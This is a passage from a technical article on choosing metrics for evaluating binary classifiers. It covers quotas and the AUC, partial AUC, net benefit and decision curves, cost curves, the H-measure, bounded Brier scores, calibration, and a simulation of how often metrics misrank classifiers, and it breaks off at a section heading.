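Limits on capacity are much more common. A ward has so many free beds, a bank employs so many fraud investigators, and a team of human reviewers can read so many reports in a day. Suppose that the user must act on a share q of all cases, and acts on those with the highest scores. The true positives and the false positives then have to add up to q, so (1-π)f = q − πt. Substituting this into the expected utility, measured against labelling everything negative, gives

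πD+ t − D-(q − πt) = π(D+ + D-)t − qD-.

The last term is the same for every classifier, so the ranking depends only on the TPR. The ratio of D- to D+, which was decisive for separate decisions, no longer affects the ranking. When the number of flagged cases is fixed, the only way to improve is to swap a flagged negative for an unflagged positive. Each swap corrects one mistake of each kind and gains D+ + D-, just as a right pick does in the pair problem. Flores and colleagues, whose example is the allocation of intensive-care beds, reach the same result in terms of costs. For a fixed quota, the total cost is a constant minus the number of true positives.

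Under a quota, two classifiers can give a case the same probability of being positive and still label it differently. Hand and Anagnostopoulos consider this reasonable because the quota is an extra fact about the situation.

The cost ratio is irrelevant only if the user will fill every place. Flores and colleagues note that metrics for a fixed quota presuppose that more people would benefit from a positive label than there are places. If the earlier example, with 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive, D+ = 3 and D- = 1, also had 100 places, filling them with Q's highest-scoring cases would reach about 22 positives and 78 negatives, for a net loss of about 13, so the places should stay empty. By contrast, once a bank has hired salaried investigators, having them look into an honest payment costs little more than leaving them idle, so D- is close to zero and every place is worth filling.

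The quota also has to be set independently of the classifier. If the hospital can add beds, or the bank decides how many investigators to hire after seeing how well the classifier works, the number of places depends on the classifier and on how bad each kind of mistake is. Each case can then be decided independently of the others again, at least in the long run.

### When nobody knows the share yet

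The AUC is the right measure when the user knows that there will be a quota but not what it will be, and regards every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A user who knows the quota doesn't need the AUC, because the TPR at that quota gives the right ranking.

Drawing a share at random in this way has the same effect as using the score of a random case as the threshold, as Flach and colleagues did in their reply to Hand. A random positive outscores that case half the time if the case is also positive, and with a probability equal to the AUC if it is negative. The average share of cases that are true positives is therefore

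π(π/2 + (1-π)AUC).

This average increases with the AUC. The term containing D- averages to D-/2 for every classifier, so the AUC gives the correct ranking under every utility matrix. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues obtain the same average for users who flag a random share of cases. It was hard to believe that people choose thresholds this way, but a user with a quota doesn't choose the share.

The same quantity is the area under another curve, which plots the positives caught against the share of cases acted on. Marketers call this curve a gains chart when its vertical axis shows the TPR, and Lloyd proves that the area under it is π/2 + (1-π)AUC. In the banknote example, 44.4% of the notes are fake and the area is 0.708. A bank equally likely to be able to inspect any share of the notes, from none to all, would catch 71% of the fakes on average.

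The next table applies this to P, Q and R for 1,000 cases, 500 of them positive. Each entry is the number of positives caught.

| Share acted on | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86 | 71 | 83 |
| 30% | 257 | 214 | 250 |
| 50% | 346 | 357 | 350 |
| 70% | 408 | 500 | 450 |
| 90% | 469 | 500 | 483 |
| Average over all shares | 312.5 | 325 | 320 |

In the bottom row, the classifiers are in the same order as their AUCs (0.75 for P, 0.80 for Q and 0.78 for R). In the top row, the order is reversed. A user who can act on 100 cases takes them all from a classifier's highest-scoring group. In P's group 86% of cases are positive, compared with 83% in R's and 71% in Q's. P stays ahead of the other two until users act on 47% of cases. Q leads on average only because of users who act on about half of all cases or more.

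Su, Yuan and Zhu (2013), in *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction*, explain how this trade-off works for classifiers like P and Q, whose positives arrive at one steady rate and then at a lower one. They call the initial rate β the test's momentum, and the share of cases α over which it lasts its stamina. Their formula is

AUC = ½ + (β − π)α / (2π(1-π)).

P has a momentum of 0.857 and a stamina of 0.35, and Q has a momentum of 0.714 and a stamina of 0.70. Q has the higher AUC because its greater stamina outweighs its lower momentum. If the quota is below 35%, the extra stamina has no value, because the quota is filled before either classifier's momentum runs out.

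As with separate decisions, the AUC can misrank two classifiers only if their ROC curves cross. If one curve lies above the other throughout, its classifier catches at least as many positives whatever the quota, so the AUC ranks the two correctly.

### How close real quotas come to a uniform spread

Hand and Anagnostopoulos call the assumption of a uniform spread "seldom if ever appropriate". A uniform spread implies an average capacity of half of all cases, which few budgets would allow. In the colon study, too, most TNR values never occurred at the thresholds readers used in practice.

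The classifier with the highest AUC may not be the best if the programme can only act on up to a certain share of people. Suppose that every share from zero to that maximum is equally likely, and that half of all cases are positive. P catches the most positives on average if the maximum is below about 67%, R if it is between about 67% and 75%, and Q, which has the highest AUC, only if it is above about 75%.

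Flores and colleagues nonetheless recommend the AUC for uncertain quotas. They sort decisions by whether the user decides each case separately or has a quota, and by whether the user knows the threshold or quota when choosing a classifier.

| | Known when choosing | Uncertain when choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | Net benefit (expected utility counted in true positives), or accuracy if both mistakes are equally bad | Brier score or log loss |
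| Quota | Precision or TPR among the cases acted on | AUC, or the area under the curve of precision against TPR |

The distinction between the rows is the most useful part of this scheme, because it separates problems where the cost ratio matters from those where it doesn't. The recommendation of the AUC is weaker. Flores and colleagues support it with Hand's formula, but that formula describes users who each choose the best threshold for their own costs, and those users belong in the top row. The calculation with random shares is a better argument for the AUC, but it works only if the shares are spread uniformly, and a quota is rarely that uncertain. For example, a hospital that doesn't know whether it will have 15 or 25 beds still knows that it won't have a bed for every patient.

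They also say that most real deployments involve separate decisions with an uncertain threshold. This is a judgement, because their survey counted the metrics in conference papers, not how people use classifiers. If it is correct, AUC is the right measure for only a small part of the field.

The uniform assumption holds exactly in one common arrangement, where reviewers work through a whole batch of cases, such as a day's scans, at a steady pace and use the scores only to decide the order. The share of cases they have reviewed then rises from 0 to 1 at a constant rate. The average share of the list ahead of a random positive is π/2 + (1-π)(1-AUC). In a batch of 1,000 scans with 500 positives, a positive has on average 375 scans ahead of it under P, 360 under R and 350 under Q. The average would be 250 under a perfect order and 500 under a random one.

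If the harm from waiting grows in proportion to the wait, and grows faster for positives than for negatives, the AUC ranks classifiers correctly whatever the exact rates. Q's weak start matters less than under a quota, because the reviewers also reach the cases further down. This result fails if the first hour of waiting does much more harm than the fifth, as it may for a stroke, or if the reviewers regularly stop before finishing the list.

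### Partial AUC

The usual remedy for irrelevant thresholds is to calculate the area under only part of the ROC curve, most often from an FPR of zero up to the highest acceptable FPR. Up to an FPR of 0.1, the partial areas are 0.030 for P, 0.025 for R and 0.0125 for Q, which is the right order for a 10% quota. P remains first for any upper limit on the FPR up to 0.5.

The partial area ranks classifiers correctly for one decision, in which the user can tolerate a fixed number of false alarms and every tolerance up to some limit is equally likely. At any given tolerance, f is the same for every classifier, so expected utility rises with t alone. A ward whose nurses will switch off an alarm after too many false calls comes close to this. Flores and colleagues object that it isn't clear why anyone would limit the range of FPRs, or why a uniform average over them would mean anything, but both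 make sense for this decision.

Most budgets cover true alarms as well as false ones, since investigating a real fraud also takes time. The same quota then gives different classifiers different FPRs. If half of all cases are positive, a 10% quota means an FPR of about 0.03 for P and 0.06 for Q, so the same range of FPRs covers different quotas for P and Q. The mismatch nearly disappears when positives are rare and the quota is many times larger than their number. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent and the bank can check one in a hundred, every classifier has an FPR between about 0.9% and 1%, because nearly all the payments the bank checks are honest.

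A user with a real quota can avoid the approximation by averaging the positives caught over the plausible range of shares of cases to act on, which is the area under part of the gains chart. If the bank in the table above expected to act on between 5% and 15% of cases, with every share in that range equally likely, the averages would be 86 for P, 83 for R and 71 for Q.

A partial AUC can be incoherent even when its range is sensible. Hand and Anagnostopoulos report a referee's remark that its coherence depends on how the evaluator picks the interval and how the user picks a threshold within it. An evaluator who fixes a range of FPRs or shares, and treats every value in it as equally likely, applies the same standard to every classifier. The standard varies between classifiers if the evaluator instead fixes a range of probabilities and lets each classifier's own scores set the weights within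 it. Flores and colleagues derive a version of this second kind, find that Hand's objection still applies to it, and advise against using it.

Su and colleagues find the partial AUC unsatisfying because someone has to choose a subjective cut-off in advance. That is a weak reason to return to the full AUC, which amounts to setting the cut-off at 1. The more serious objection is statistical: *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that comparisons of partial areas may lack power and can depend heavily on the chosen range. In the CT study of 109 patients, limiting the false positive rate to 0.1 would leave a partial AUC that depends on only about 6 of the 58 normal images. The full AUC is more precise because it uses all 58, but much of that precision concerns thresholds that a user with a small quota will never reach.

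## Measures that state the costs

When a user decides each case separately, the ratio of D- to D+ helps determine which classifier is best, so an evaluator must include it in the measure. Some measures take one exact ratio, others take a range of ratios, and a few have a spread of ratios built into their formulas. The right measure depends on how much the evaluator knows about the costs and on whether the user will learn more before acting.

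### When the evaluator knows the costs

An evaluator who knows D+ and D- should compare expected utilities at the threshold the user will apply. Two popular measures do this on other scales. The first is the expected cost, which Ferrer recommends for yes-or-no decisions. It counts what a classifier loses compared with a perfect one:

expected cost = πD+(1 − t) + (1-π)D- f.

Labelling everything negative costs πD+, and labelling everything positive costs (1-π)D-. Ferrer divides by the smaller of the two:

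normalised expected cost = expected cost / min(πD+, (1-π)D-).

A perfect classifier has a normalised expected cost of 0, and the best constant answer has a cost of 1. If a classifier's cost is above 1, the user would do better to give that constant answer every time.

The second measure is net benefit, which is common in medicine. It takes the value of one true positive as its unit and charges each false positive c/(1-c) of that unit:

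net benefit = πt − (c/(1-c))(1-π)f.

The factory example has D+ = 500, D- = 50 and c = 1/11, so a false positive loses a tenth of what a true positive gains.

| | A | B | Label everything short-lived | Perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 3.5 | −3.5 | 65 | 90 |
| Expected cost | 86.5 | 93.5 | 25 | 0 |
| Normalised expected cost | 3.46 | 3.74 | 1 | 0 |
| Net benefit | 0.327 | 0.313 | 0.450 | 0.500 |

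Each row is a rescaling of the others. Net benefit times D+ is the expected utility relative to labelling everything negative, and D+ × (π − net benefit) is the expected cost. For A, the expected cost is 500 × (0.5 − 0.327) = 86.5. All four rows must therefore rank the classifiers identically on one test set with one pair of gains.

Net benefit is easier to misread than the normalised cost. A's net benefit of 0.327 is well above zero, but zero is the score for labelling every component long-lived, which loses 160 per component. Ferrer prefers the normalised cost because 3.46 is plainly a bad result without further comparison. Net benefit has the more concrete unit, though. A's lead of 0.014 over B is worth 14 extra true positives per 1,000 components with no extra false alarms.

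Ferrer suggests putting the prevalence expected in deployment into these formulas and taking only the error rates from the test data, so there is no need to discard or duplicate cases to change the class balance. If a tenth of the components were short-lived, the normalised costs would be 0.79 for A and 0.54 for B, so both would be worth using.

### Decision curves

Often the evaluator knows the costs only roughly, or the costs differ between clinics. Vickers and Elkin proposed decision curve analysis for this situation in 2006. It plots a model's net benefit against the threshold probability, which equals the cost share c. The plot also has a horizontal line at zero for treating nobody and a falling curve for treating everybody. The falling curve is π − (1-π)c/(1-c), which crosses zero where c equals the prevalence π. A model is useful at the thresholds where its curve is above both.

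*Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) reports a typical result for a classifier designed to detect a heart-valve defect in ultrasound recordings. The classifier's net benefit is above zero at every threshold examined, but below a threshold of about 0.23, treating everyone as having the defect is slightly better. The defect was common among the study's patients, which raises the net benefit of treating everyone. In a clinic with fewer affected patients, the classifier would be useful at lower thresholds too, provided it separates the classes equally well there.

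Readers of a decision curve still have to think about costs, because if two models' curves cross, they need to know which side of the crossing applies. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* therefore says that researchers should choose the threshold, or a range of thresholds, with clinical experts and groups of patients before calculating anything. If they chose the range afterwards, they could pick the one where their own model looks best.

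### Whether the threshold can still move

When the costs are uncertain, the evaluator also needs to know whether they will become known before the threshold is set, because the same uncertainty can favor different classifiers in the two cases. A device that prints a probability lets each hospital set a threshold after working out its own costs, but one that prints only "yes" or "no" has its threshold fixed at the factory.

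Dyrland and colleagues handle uncertain utilities by averaging the possible utility matrices, weighted by their probabilities, and treating the average as certain. They reason that whoever labels a case is uncertain about both its class and the correct utilities. If these are independent, each label has the same expected utility as under the average matrix. If the uncertainty treats both classes alike, the average matrix is the one that corresponds to accuracy.

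The argument is correct for someone who has to act before learning the costs. Suppose half of all cases are positive and (D+, D-) is equally likely to be (3, 1) or (1, 3). The average is (2, 2), so expected utility relative to labelling everything negative is t − f, which is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.50 for P and 0.40 for either of R's corner points.

A user who learns the costs first can choose a different point for each set of costs. If the gains are (3, 1), flagging everyone is the best use of P and yields 1.00, while R's lenient threshold yields 1.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.10. If the gains are (1, 3), P yields 0.15 and R yields 0.10 at its strict threshold.

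| | P | Q | R | No classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed in advance | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Threshold set once the costs are known | 0.575 | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.50 |

R overtakes P because R has two useful thresholds and P has one. The final column also shows that most of the value in the second row comes from knowing the costs, because a user who knows them can flag everyone in one situation and no one in the other without any classifier.

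The same distinction applies when one classifier serves several problems with different utilities. Averaging the utility matrices is right only if all the problems must share one threshold. Otherwise the evaluator should find the best achievable utility for each matrix and average the results. A user may also learn only part of the utilities, for example that misses are worse than false alarms but not by how much. The evaluator can then use the same method, with a best threshold for each thing the user might learn.

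In either case the evaluator should average the gains, not their ratios. The ratio D-/D+ is 1/3 in one situation and 3 in the other. These average to 5/3, but the correct ratio for a fixed threshold is 1.

### Cost curves

A cost curve shows the best achievable loss at every cost share in one picture. Drummond and Holte devised it, and Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Technical Note*, describe the version used here. The horizontal axis is c. The vertical axis is the expected cost, with D+ and D- scaled to add up to 2. (Drummond and Holte's original axis combines the costs with the prevalence in a single number.)

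At a fixed threshold, t and f don't change, so the loss is a straight line in c. Each point on the ROC curve therefore becomes a line on the cost plot. When half of all cases are positive, P has three lines:

- c, for flagging everyone
- 0.4 − 0.3c, for flagging its upper group
- 1 − c, for flagging no one

A user who knows c chooses the line that is lowest at c. The cost curve is the lower edge of all the lines, and for P it switches lines at c = 0.31 and c = 0.86. Points on an ROC curve that lie below its convex hull become lines that are never lowest, so they don't affect the cost curve.

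The vertical distance between two cost curves is the difference in loss between the two classifiers, which a reader would have to work out from slopes on an ROC plot. R is better than P when c is between 0.17 and 0.43, P is better between 0.43 and 0.86, and they tie elsewhere.

If every cost share is equally likely, the area under the loss curve is the average loss. This is 0.143 for Q, 0.181 for P and 0.183 for R, compared with 0.25 without a classifier. The ROC AUC ranks R above P, though a gap as small as theirs would mean little in a real study.

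### The H-measure

Hand's alternative to the AUC, the H-measure, takes the same average but uses one distribution of cost shares, w(c), for every classifier. It divides the classifier's lowest loss, averaged over w(c), by the same average for the best constant answer, and subtracts the result from 1. A useless classifier scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

Hand's standard choice for w was the Beta(2,2) distribution, with density 6c(1-c). The density peaks at c = 0.5 and falls to zero at c = 0 and c = 1, and 69% of its weight lies between 0.25 and 0.75. At a prevalence of 50%, H is 0.45 for Q, 0.31 for P and 0.30 for R.

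Two researchers wrote to Hand about difficulties applying the H measure to rare events, one with a prevalence of 2.4% and the other 0.032%. If the mistakes are equally serious, labelling everything negative is nearly optimal in such problems, so a distribution centred on equal seriousness is seldom what the researcher wants. In response, *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) moved the peak to c = π, the cost share at which missing every positive costs as much as flagging every negative. The new default is Beta(1 + π, 2 − π). Hand and Anagnostopoulos write that it reduces to Beta(2, 2) when the classes are balanced, but the formula gives Beta(1.5, 1.5), which is flatter.

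Hand and Anagnostopoulos's new default distribution fits their own example poorly. They consider card fraud in which one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, and argue that a false alarm costs a phone call and a little staff time, while a missed fraud can cost thousands of dollars. The distribution peaks at c = 0.001, but it is so wide that half of its weight lies above c = 0.29, where a miss is less than about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. Only about 0.2% of the weight lies where a miss is at least 1,000 times as bad. A bank that accepted their argument should choose a much narrower distribution. Hand and Anagnostopoulos provide a parameter for this and a way to centre the distribution on an expert's guess.

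Tying the costs to the prevalence also repeats the inference from rare to valuable that Dyrland and colleagues object to in balanced accuracy.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos concede that there is "an intrinsic and fundamental arbitrariness" in choosing w. They recommend reporting H twice, once with the researcher's own distribution and once with the standard one. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) reports that the AUC's defenders object to the H-measure because it imposes a guessed distribution of costs. It does, but omitting the guess doesn't help someone who makes separate decisions, because the AUC then implies a distribution of costs that nobody chose and that differs between classifiers. The guess in the H-measure can at least be disputed. The standard version loses much of this advantage, because a researcher can accept the default without thinking about costs. When a review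 recommended the H-measure for all future evaluations of classifiers, Hand and colleagues answered that the choice of measure should depend on the aims of the study.

### The Brier score and log loss

Two much older scores, the Brier score and log loss, are also averages over costs. If s is the stated probability that a case is positive, the Brier score is the average over all cases of s² for negatives and (1 − s)² for positives. Log loss uses −ln(1 − s) and −ln s instead. Machine-learning researchers constantly use log loss to train classifiers but seldom use either score to compare them. In Flores and colleagues' survey of 2024 conference papers, fewer than 15% reported a score of this kind.

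The Brier score can be linked to costs by supposing that each user treats the stated probability s as correct and flags a case when s is above the user's cost share c. Take a positive case with s = 0.3. Users whose cost share is below 0.3 flag it and lose nothing. Users with a higher cost share miss it, and each loses 2(1 − c) when the two costs add up to 2. Adding up these losses over cost shares from 0.3 to 1 gives (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, which is the case's contribution to the Brier score. The same sum for a negative case gives s². The Brier score is therefore the average loss when every cost share is equally likely. For P, whose probabilities are accurate, it is 0.181, the same as the area under the cost curve.

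Log loss spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of the cost ratio, so users for whom a miss is 10 to 100 times as bad as a false alarm count as much as those for whom it is 1 to 10 times as bad. This is why it penalizes confident mistakes so heavily. A positive case with a stated probability of 0 makes log loss infinite, because users would have ignored the case no matter how much worse a miss was for them than a false alarm.

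*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) presents the whole family of proper scoring rules in terms of the costs of decisions. A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the stated probabilities match the probabilities used to take the expectation. Anyone can construct one by choosing a set of costs, making the decision with the lowest expected cost under the stated probabilities, and recording the cost that results.

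### Counting only plausible costs

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argued in 2017 that the Brier score does not measure clinical usefulness, because no clinician would accept most of the cost ratios it averages over. In deciding on a lymph node biopsy, for example, a sensible threshold might be 5%, 10% or 20%. Half of the Brier score's weight goes to thresholds above 50%, which make sense only if an unnecessary biopsy is worse than a missed cancer.

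Flores and colleagues accept the point and restrict the average to an interval from a to b. The calculation is short. Clip every stated probability to the interval, so that anything below a becomes a and anything above b becomes b, and compute the Brier score. Then do the same with the true labels in place of the probabilities, subtract, and divide by b − a. The result is the average loss for cost shares spread evenly between a and b, again with the two costs adding up to 2. Log loss has a bounded version that works the same way on the log-odds scale. (Flores and colleagues print the Brier identities without a factor of 2 and the bounded log loss without a minus sign.)

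For users with cost shares between 0.7 and 0.9, clipping P's probabilities to that range leaves 0.857 unchanged and raises 0.308 to 0.7. At a prevalence of 50%, P's clipped Brier score is 0.2814. Labels clipped to the same range score 0.25, and dividing the difference by the range's width of 0.2 gives 0.157. The table gives the corresponding figures for the other classifiers, and lower is better.

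| Cost shares, evenly spread | P | Q | R | No classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.181 | 0.143 | 0.183 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.173 | 0.200 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.200 |

In the bottom row, false alarms are between about 2.3 and 9 times as bad as misses, and the classifiers rank P, R, Q, the reverse of their order by AUC. The full Brier score puts Q first by a wide margin, so it would mislead these users too. In the middle row, P is no better than flagging everyone.

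Flores and colleagues tested the idea on breast cancer prevention. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of cancer exceeds a threshold, which different guidelines have set at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. They compared two logistic regression models with two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They adjusted one XGBoost version during training to focus on the 2% threshold.

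| Measure | Logistic | Logistic with breast density | XGBoost | XGBoost focused on 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.601 | 0.606 | 0.574 | 0.591 |
| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Log loss | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| Bounded Brier score, 1.66% to 3% | 0.000662 | 0.000662 | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |
| Bounded log loss, 1.66% to 3% | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

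The focused model is the worst of the four when scored over the full range of cost shares, but the best, by nearly a fifth, over the range that doctors dispute. The logistic model with breast density has the highest AUC but no advantage in the disputed range. Flores and colleagues report that the result holds when the limits of that range move moderately. It reverses as the range widens towards the full one, because the focused model does badly at high cost shares that don't arise in this decision.

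They also repeated the analysis by Assel and colleagues and found that bounded Brier scores ranked the tests much as net benefit at a 5% threshold did. The rankings differed only where net benefit changed considerably within the interval of thresholds. Choosing an interval still requires a judgement about costs, but a doctor can probably say which thresholds are too low or too high more easily than how widely a Beta distribution should spread.

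### How much is at stake at each threshold

A distribution of cost shares does not fully describe a group of users, because c fixes only the ratio of D- to D+. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups of patients. In one group, whose threshold is 10%, a preventive drug does little good and little harm. Patients in the other group are frail. The drug may save their lives or kill them, and the benefit and harm balance at a threshold of 11%. A model that serves both groups should be judged almost entirely by its performance at 11%, even though the groups are equally large.

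Averaging net benefit across thresholds assumes that D+ is the same for all patients, because net benefit takes one true positive as its unit. The Brier score assumes instead that the sum of D+ and D- is the same for all patients. The ranking of P and R can depend on which assumption is made. Suppose half of all cases are positive, the cost share is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75, and each user sets the best threshold.

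| What is the same for all users | P | R |
|---|---|---|
| D+ and D- add up to 4 | 0.575 | 0.600 |
| D+ is 1 | 0.242 | 0.233 |
| D- is 1 | 0.525 | 0.567 |

P is better when D+ is constant, and R is better in the other two rows.

A simple model of treatment helps in choosing between these assumptions. D- is the burden of treating a healthy person, made up of money and side effects. D+ is the medical benefit of treating a sick person minus the same burden. D+ and D- therefore add up to the medical benefit, which is constant if the treatment works equally well for everyone and only the burden varies. Flores and colleagues describe prostate cancer patients who agree on the value of survival but disagree about life with the side effects, which fits the Brier score's assumption of a constant sum.

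*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* gives cases where net benefit's assumption that the sum of D+ and D- is constant fails. Prescribing statins together with a lifestyle change prevents more heart disease than the lifestyle change alone, so the sum is larger for the combination. In screening for prostate cancer, older men have fewer years to gain and a higher risk of complications, so D+ falls with age as D- rises, and the sum stays constant only if the two changes happen to cancel. When one treatment is more effective than another, the assumption holds only if its added drawbacks exactly equal its added benefit, as may happen with two drugs for osteoporosis.

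Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues propose a continuous net benefit, which adds up D+ × (share of true positives) − D- × (share of false positives) over all the thresholds in use. D+ is the benefit of treating a true positive and D- is the harm of treating a false positive, and both are specified at each threshold. If a lifestyle programme prevents half as many heart attacks as statins do, its net benefit counts half as much in the total. This is ordinary expected utility for a model that informs many decisions. It requires more information than a decision curve does about how well the treatments work, which medical trials often measure.

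### Calibration

Decision curves, the Brier score and log loss all assume that the user acts on the classifier's stated probabilities, while the AUC uses only the order of those probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities are accurate.

If P's developers mistakenly halved all its probabilities, its AUC would still be 0.75. But the two groups would have stated probabilities of 0.43 and 0.15, so a user with a cost share of 0.5 would flag nobody, and that user's loss would double from 0.25 to 0.50. The Brier score would rise from 0.181 to 0.261, which is worse than the 0.25 from giving every case a probability of 0.5.

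The increase of 0.080 is the calibration loss, and the original 0.181 is the refinement loss, which measures how well the classifier separates the classes. Since both are in the same unit, they can be added and traded off. Many papers instead report the AUC and a separate calibration error, but Ferrer and Ramos point out that readers then can't tell which model is better when one has the higher AUC and the other is better calibrated. When Flores and colleagues compared breast cancer models, XGBoost separated the cases slightly less well than logistic regression, but it was so much better calibrated that its average loss was lower.

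Ferrer and Ramos go further and argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful classifier. A model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a doctor tell patients apart, and a somewhat miscalibrated model can still lead to good decisions. They would use calibration measures only during development, to decide whether the scores are worth correcting. This is sound advice for comparing models on data like the data they will be used on, because the proper score already accounts for the harm from miscalibration.

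The harm from miscalibration also depends on what the user can do about it. A user with enough labelled cases can find the best threshold by trial, even if the scores are wrong as probabilities, and needs only the ROC curve, but one who has to trust the printed probability bears the full calibration loss. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* suggests showing both situations on one plot, with the net benefit at the best threshold for each cost share drawn above the usual decision curve. The gap between the two curves is the net benefit that recalibration could add.

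The simulated example there has 10,000 cases, a fifth of them positive, with scores centred on 0.6 for positives and 0.4 for negatives. Positives and negatives are equally likely to score 0.5, so the true probability of being positive at that score equals the prevalence, 20%. A doctor who read 0.5 as a probability would overtreat badly, and the gap between the two curves is large at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. The upper curve is an estimate from limited data, so the paper advises showing the uncertainty in both curves before anyone decides that recalibration is worthwhile.

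### When prevalence changes

A calibrated classifier becomes miscalibrated when it is used where the condition is rarer. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) consider the case in which each class looks the same everywhere and only the prevalence differs. The predictions can then be corrected by multiplying the odds of being positive by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old ones. A scan with a 50% probability of disease in a balanced test set has a 10% probability in a clinic where a tenth of patients are ill.

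They prove that the AUC of a calibrated classifier is an average, over prevalences, of its accuracy after this correction. (Their formula has a stray factor of ½.) The prevalences in the average come from the classifier's own scores, so Hand's objection applies in a new form, because each model is judged on a different set of hypothetical populations.

Their alternative fixes the cost share and uses experts' estimates of the lowest and highest plausible prevalence. It then averages net benefit between these limits, with even weight on the log-odds scale because prevalence can differ between populations by factors of ten. If the limits are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, for example, about half of the weight lies on each side of 1 in 1,000. As in the bounded log loss, clipping the probabilities gives this average without a separate calculation for every prevalence.

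Suppose that catching a positive is worth three times as much as clearing a negative, and that prevalence is between 5% and 20%. If each clinic adjusts its threshold to its own prevalence, the average net benefit is 0.037 for P, 0.026 for R and 0.017 for Q, which again reverses the order by AUC. The model has to be calibrated only over the range of probabilities where these prevalences and costs can place the threshold. If there is a single known cost share c, it is enough that cases scored above c have a true probability above c and cases scored below c have a true probability below c.

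Flores, Smith and colleagues apply the method to predictions of death in intensive care, using a public part of the eICU hospital database. The AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but at any given death rate, accuracy was lower for African American patients. Separating the average loss into discrimination and calibration showed that the model distinguished African American patients' risks more sharply, but its probabilities for them were badly off, while those for Caucasian patients were almost perfectly calibrated. About a tenth of the patients were African American and about a tenth of all patients died, so the comparison rests on few deaths, and the researchers do not extend it to the full database.

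## How often metrics pick the worse classifier

F1, MCC and the AUC each misorder some pairs of classifiers under every utility matrix, but such pairs might be rare in practice. Dyrland and colleagues point out that nobody has surveyed real problems to find out. A survey would have to collect the utilities of many classification problems, the confusion matrices of the classifiers people considered for them, and the mistakes people make when they estimate utilities. Dyrland and colleagues ran a simulation instead. Other researchers have compared metrics on real data, usually without knowing the utilities.

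### A million simulated pairs

Each round of the simulation starts with a random utility matrix, a random prevalence and two random confusion matrices with that prevalence. The program then checks whether a metric ranks the two classifiers in the same order as expected utility does.

In the simulation, every prevalence from 0 to 1 is equally likely. TPR and TNR are independent and lie between 0.5 and 1, with higher values more likely and a median of 0.85, so most of the simulated classifiers are fairly good. The best of the four outcomes has a utility of 1 and the worst has 0. In one version, the utility matrices are spread evenly over all reasonable possibilities, and in another they cluster around equal gains for the two classes. To imitate a decision maker with only a rough idea of the utilities, Dyrland and colleagues also add random errors to the four entries and rank the classifiers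 with the faulty matrix.

With evenly spread utilities, accuracy misordered 8.7% of a million pairs. A faulty matrix whose errors had a standard deviation of 0.1 misordered 4%.

Part of this can be checked by hand. TPR and TNR are independent, so one classifier beats the other on both rates in half of the pairs. Every metric in the study ranks those pairs correctly, so all the mistakes come from pairs where one classifier has the higher TPR and the other the higher TNR. The simulation treats the two classes alike, so ranking by TPR gets half of these wrong, which is exactly 25% of all pairs. A similar calculation gives 8.8% for accuracy, which agrees with the simulation, and 16% for balanced accuracy. In the paper's plot, the remaining metrics fall between these.

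| Ranking by | Pairs misordered |
|---|---|
| TPR | 25% |
| Precision | between 16% and 25% |
| Balanced accuracy | 16% |
| MCC | between 8.7% and 16% |
| F1 | a little less than MCC |
| Accuracy | 8.7% |
| Utilities with errors of 0.1 | 4% |

Rough utilities rank classifiers well because a wrong exchange rate changes the order of few pairs. For example, if one classifier's TPR is higher by 0.10 and its FPR is higher by 0.05, it is better whenever m is below 2, so someone who assumes m is 1 when it is really 1.5 still ranks the pair correctly. A pair is misordered only if the value of m at which the two classifiers tie lies between the true and assumed values. The share of misordered pairs therefore grows roughly in proportion to the error in m.

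Using an inaccurate utility matrix led to the worse classifier less often than using any other metric, up to errors of about 0.15 to 0.25. With errors of 0.25, the guesses are spread over nearly the whole range of possible matrices, so the decision maker knows almost nothing about the utilities and might as well use accuracy.

### What the simulated problems leave out

Accuracy's good result depends heavily on the distributions. One gain is less than twice the other in about 42% of the evenly spread utility matrices, and more than ten times the other in only 13%. With the same distribution of classifiers and prevalences, accuracy misorders 6% of pairs when one gain is twice the other and 17% when it is ten times the other. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that missing a coming bankruptcy is 10 to 50 times as bad as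 a false warning, and ratios that large are uncommon in the simulation.

The order of the metrics can also reverse. If 2% of cases are positive and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, m is 0.98. Accuracy then misorders 25% of the simulated pairs and balanced accuracy only 0.3%, because balanced accuracy happens to weight the two errors almost exactly right. So the simulation shows that rough knowledge of the utilities is more useful than a popular metric for problems like the simulated ones, but not that accuracy is a safe choice for rare and serious conditions.

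This simulation did not include the AUC because the simulated classifiers have no scores. The 16% for balanced accuracy also applies to the AUC of classifiers that give only labels. For classifiers with scores, how often the AUC picks the worse one depends on how often their ROC curves cross near the user's operating point, which the simulation did not measure.

### Costs that differ from customer to customer

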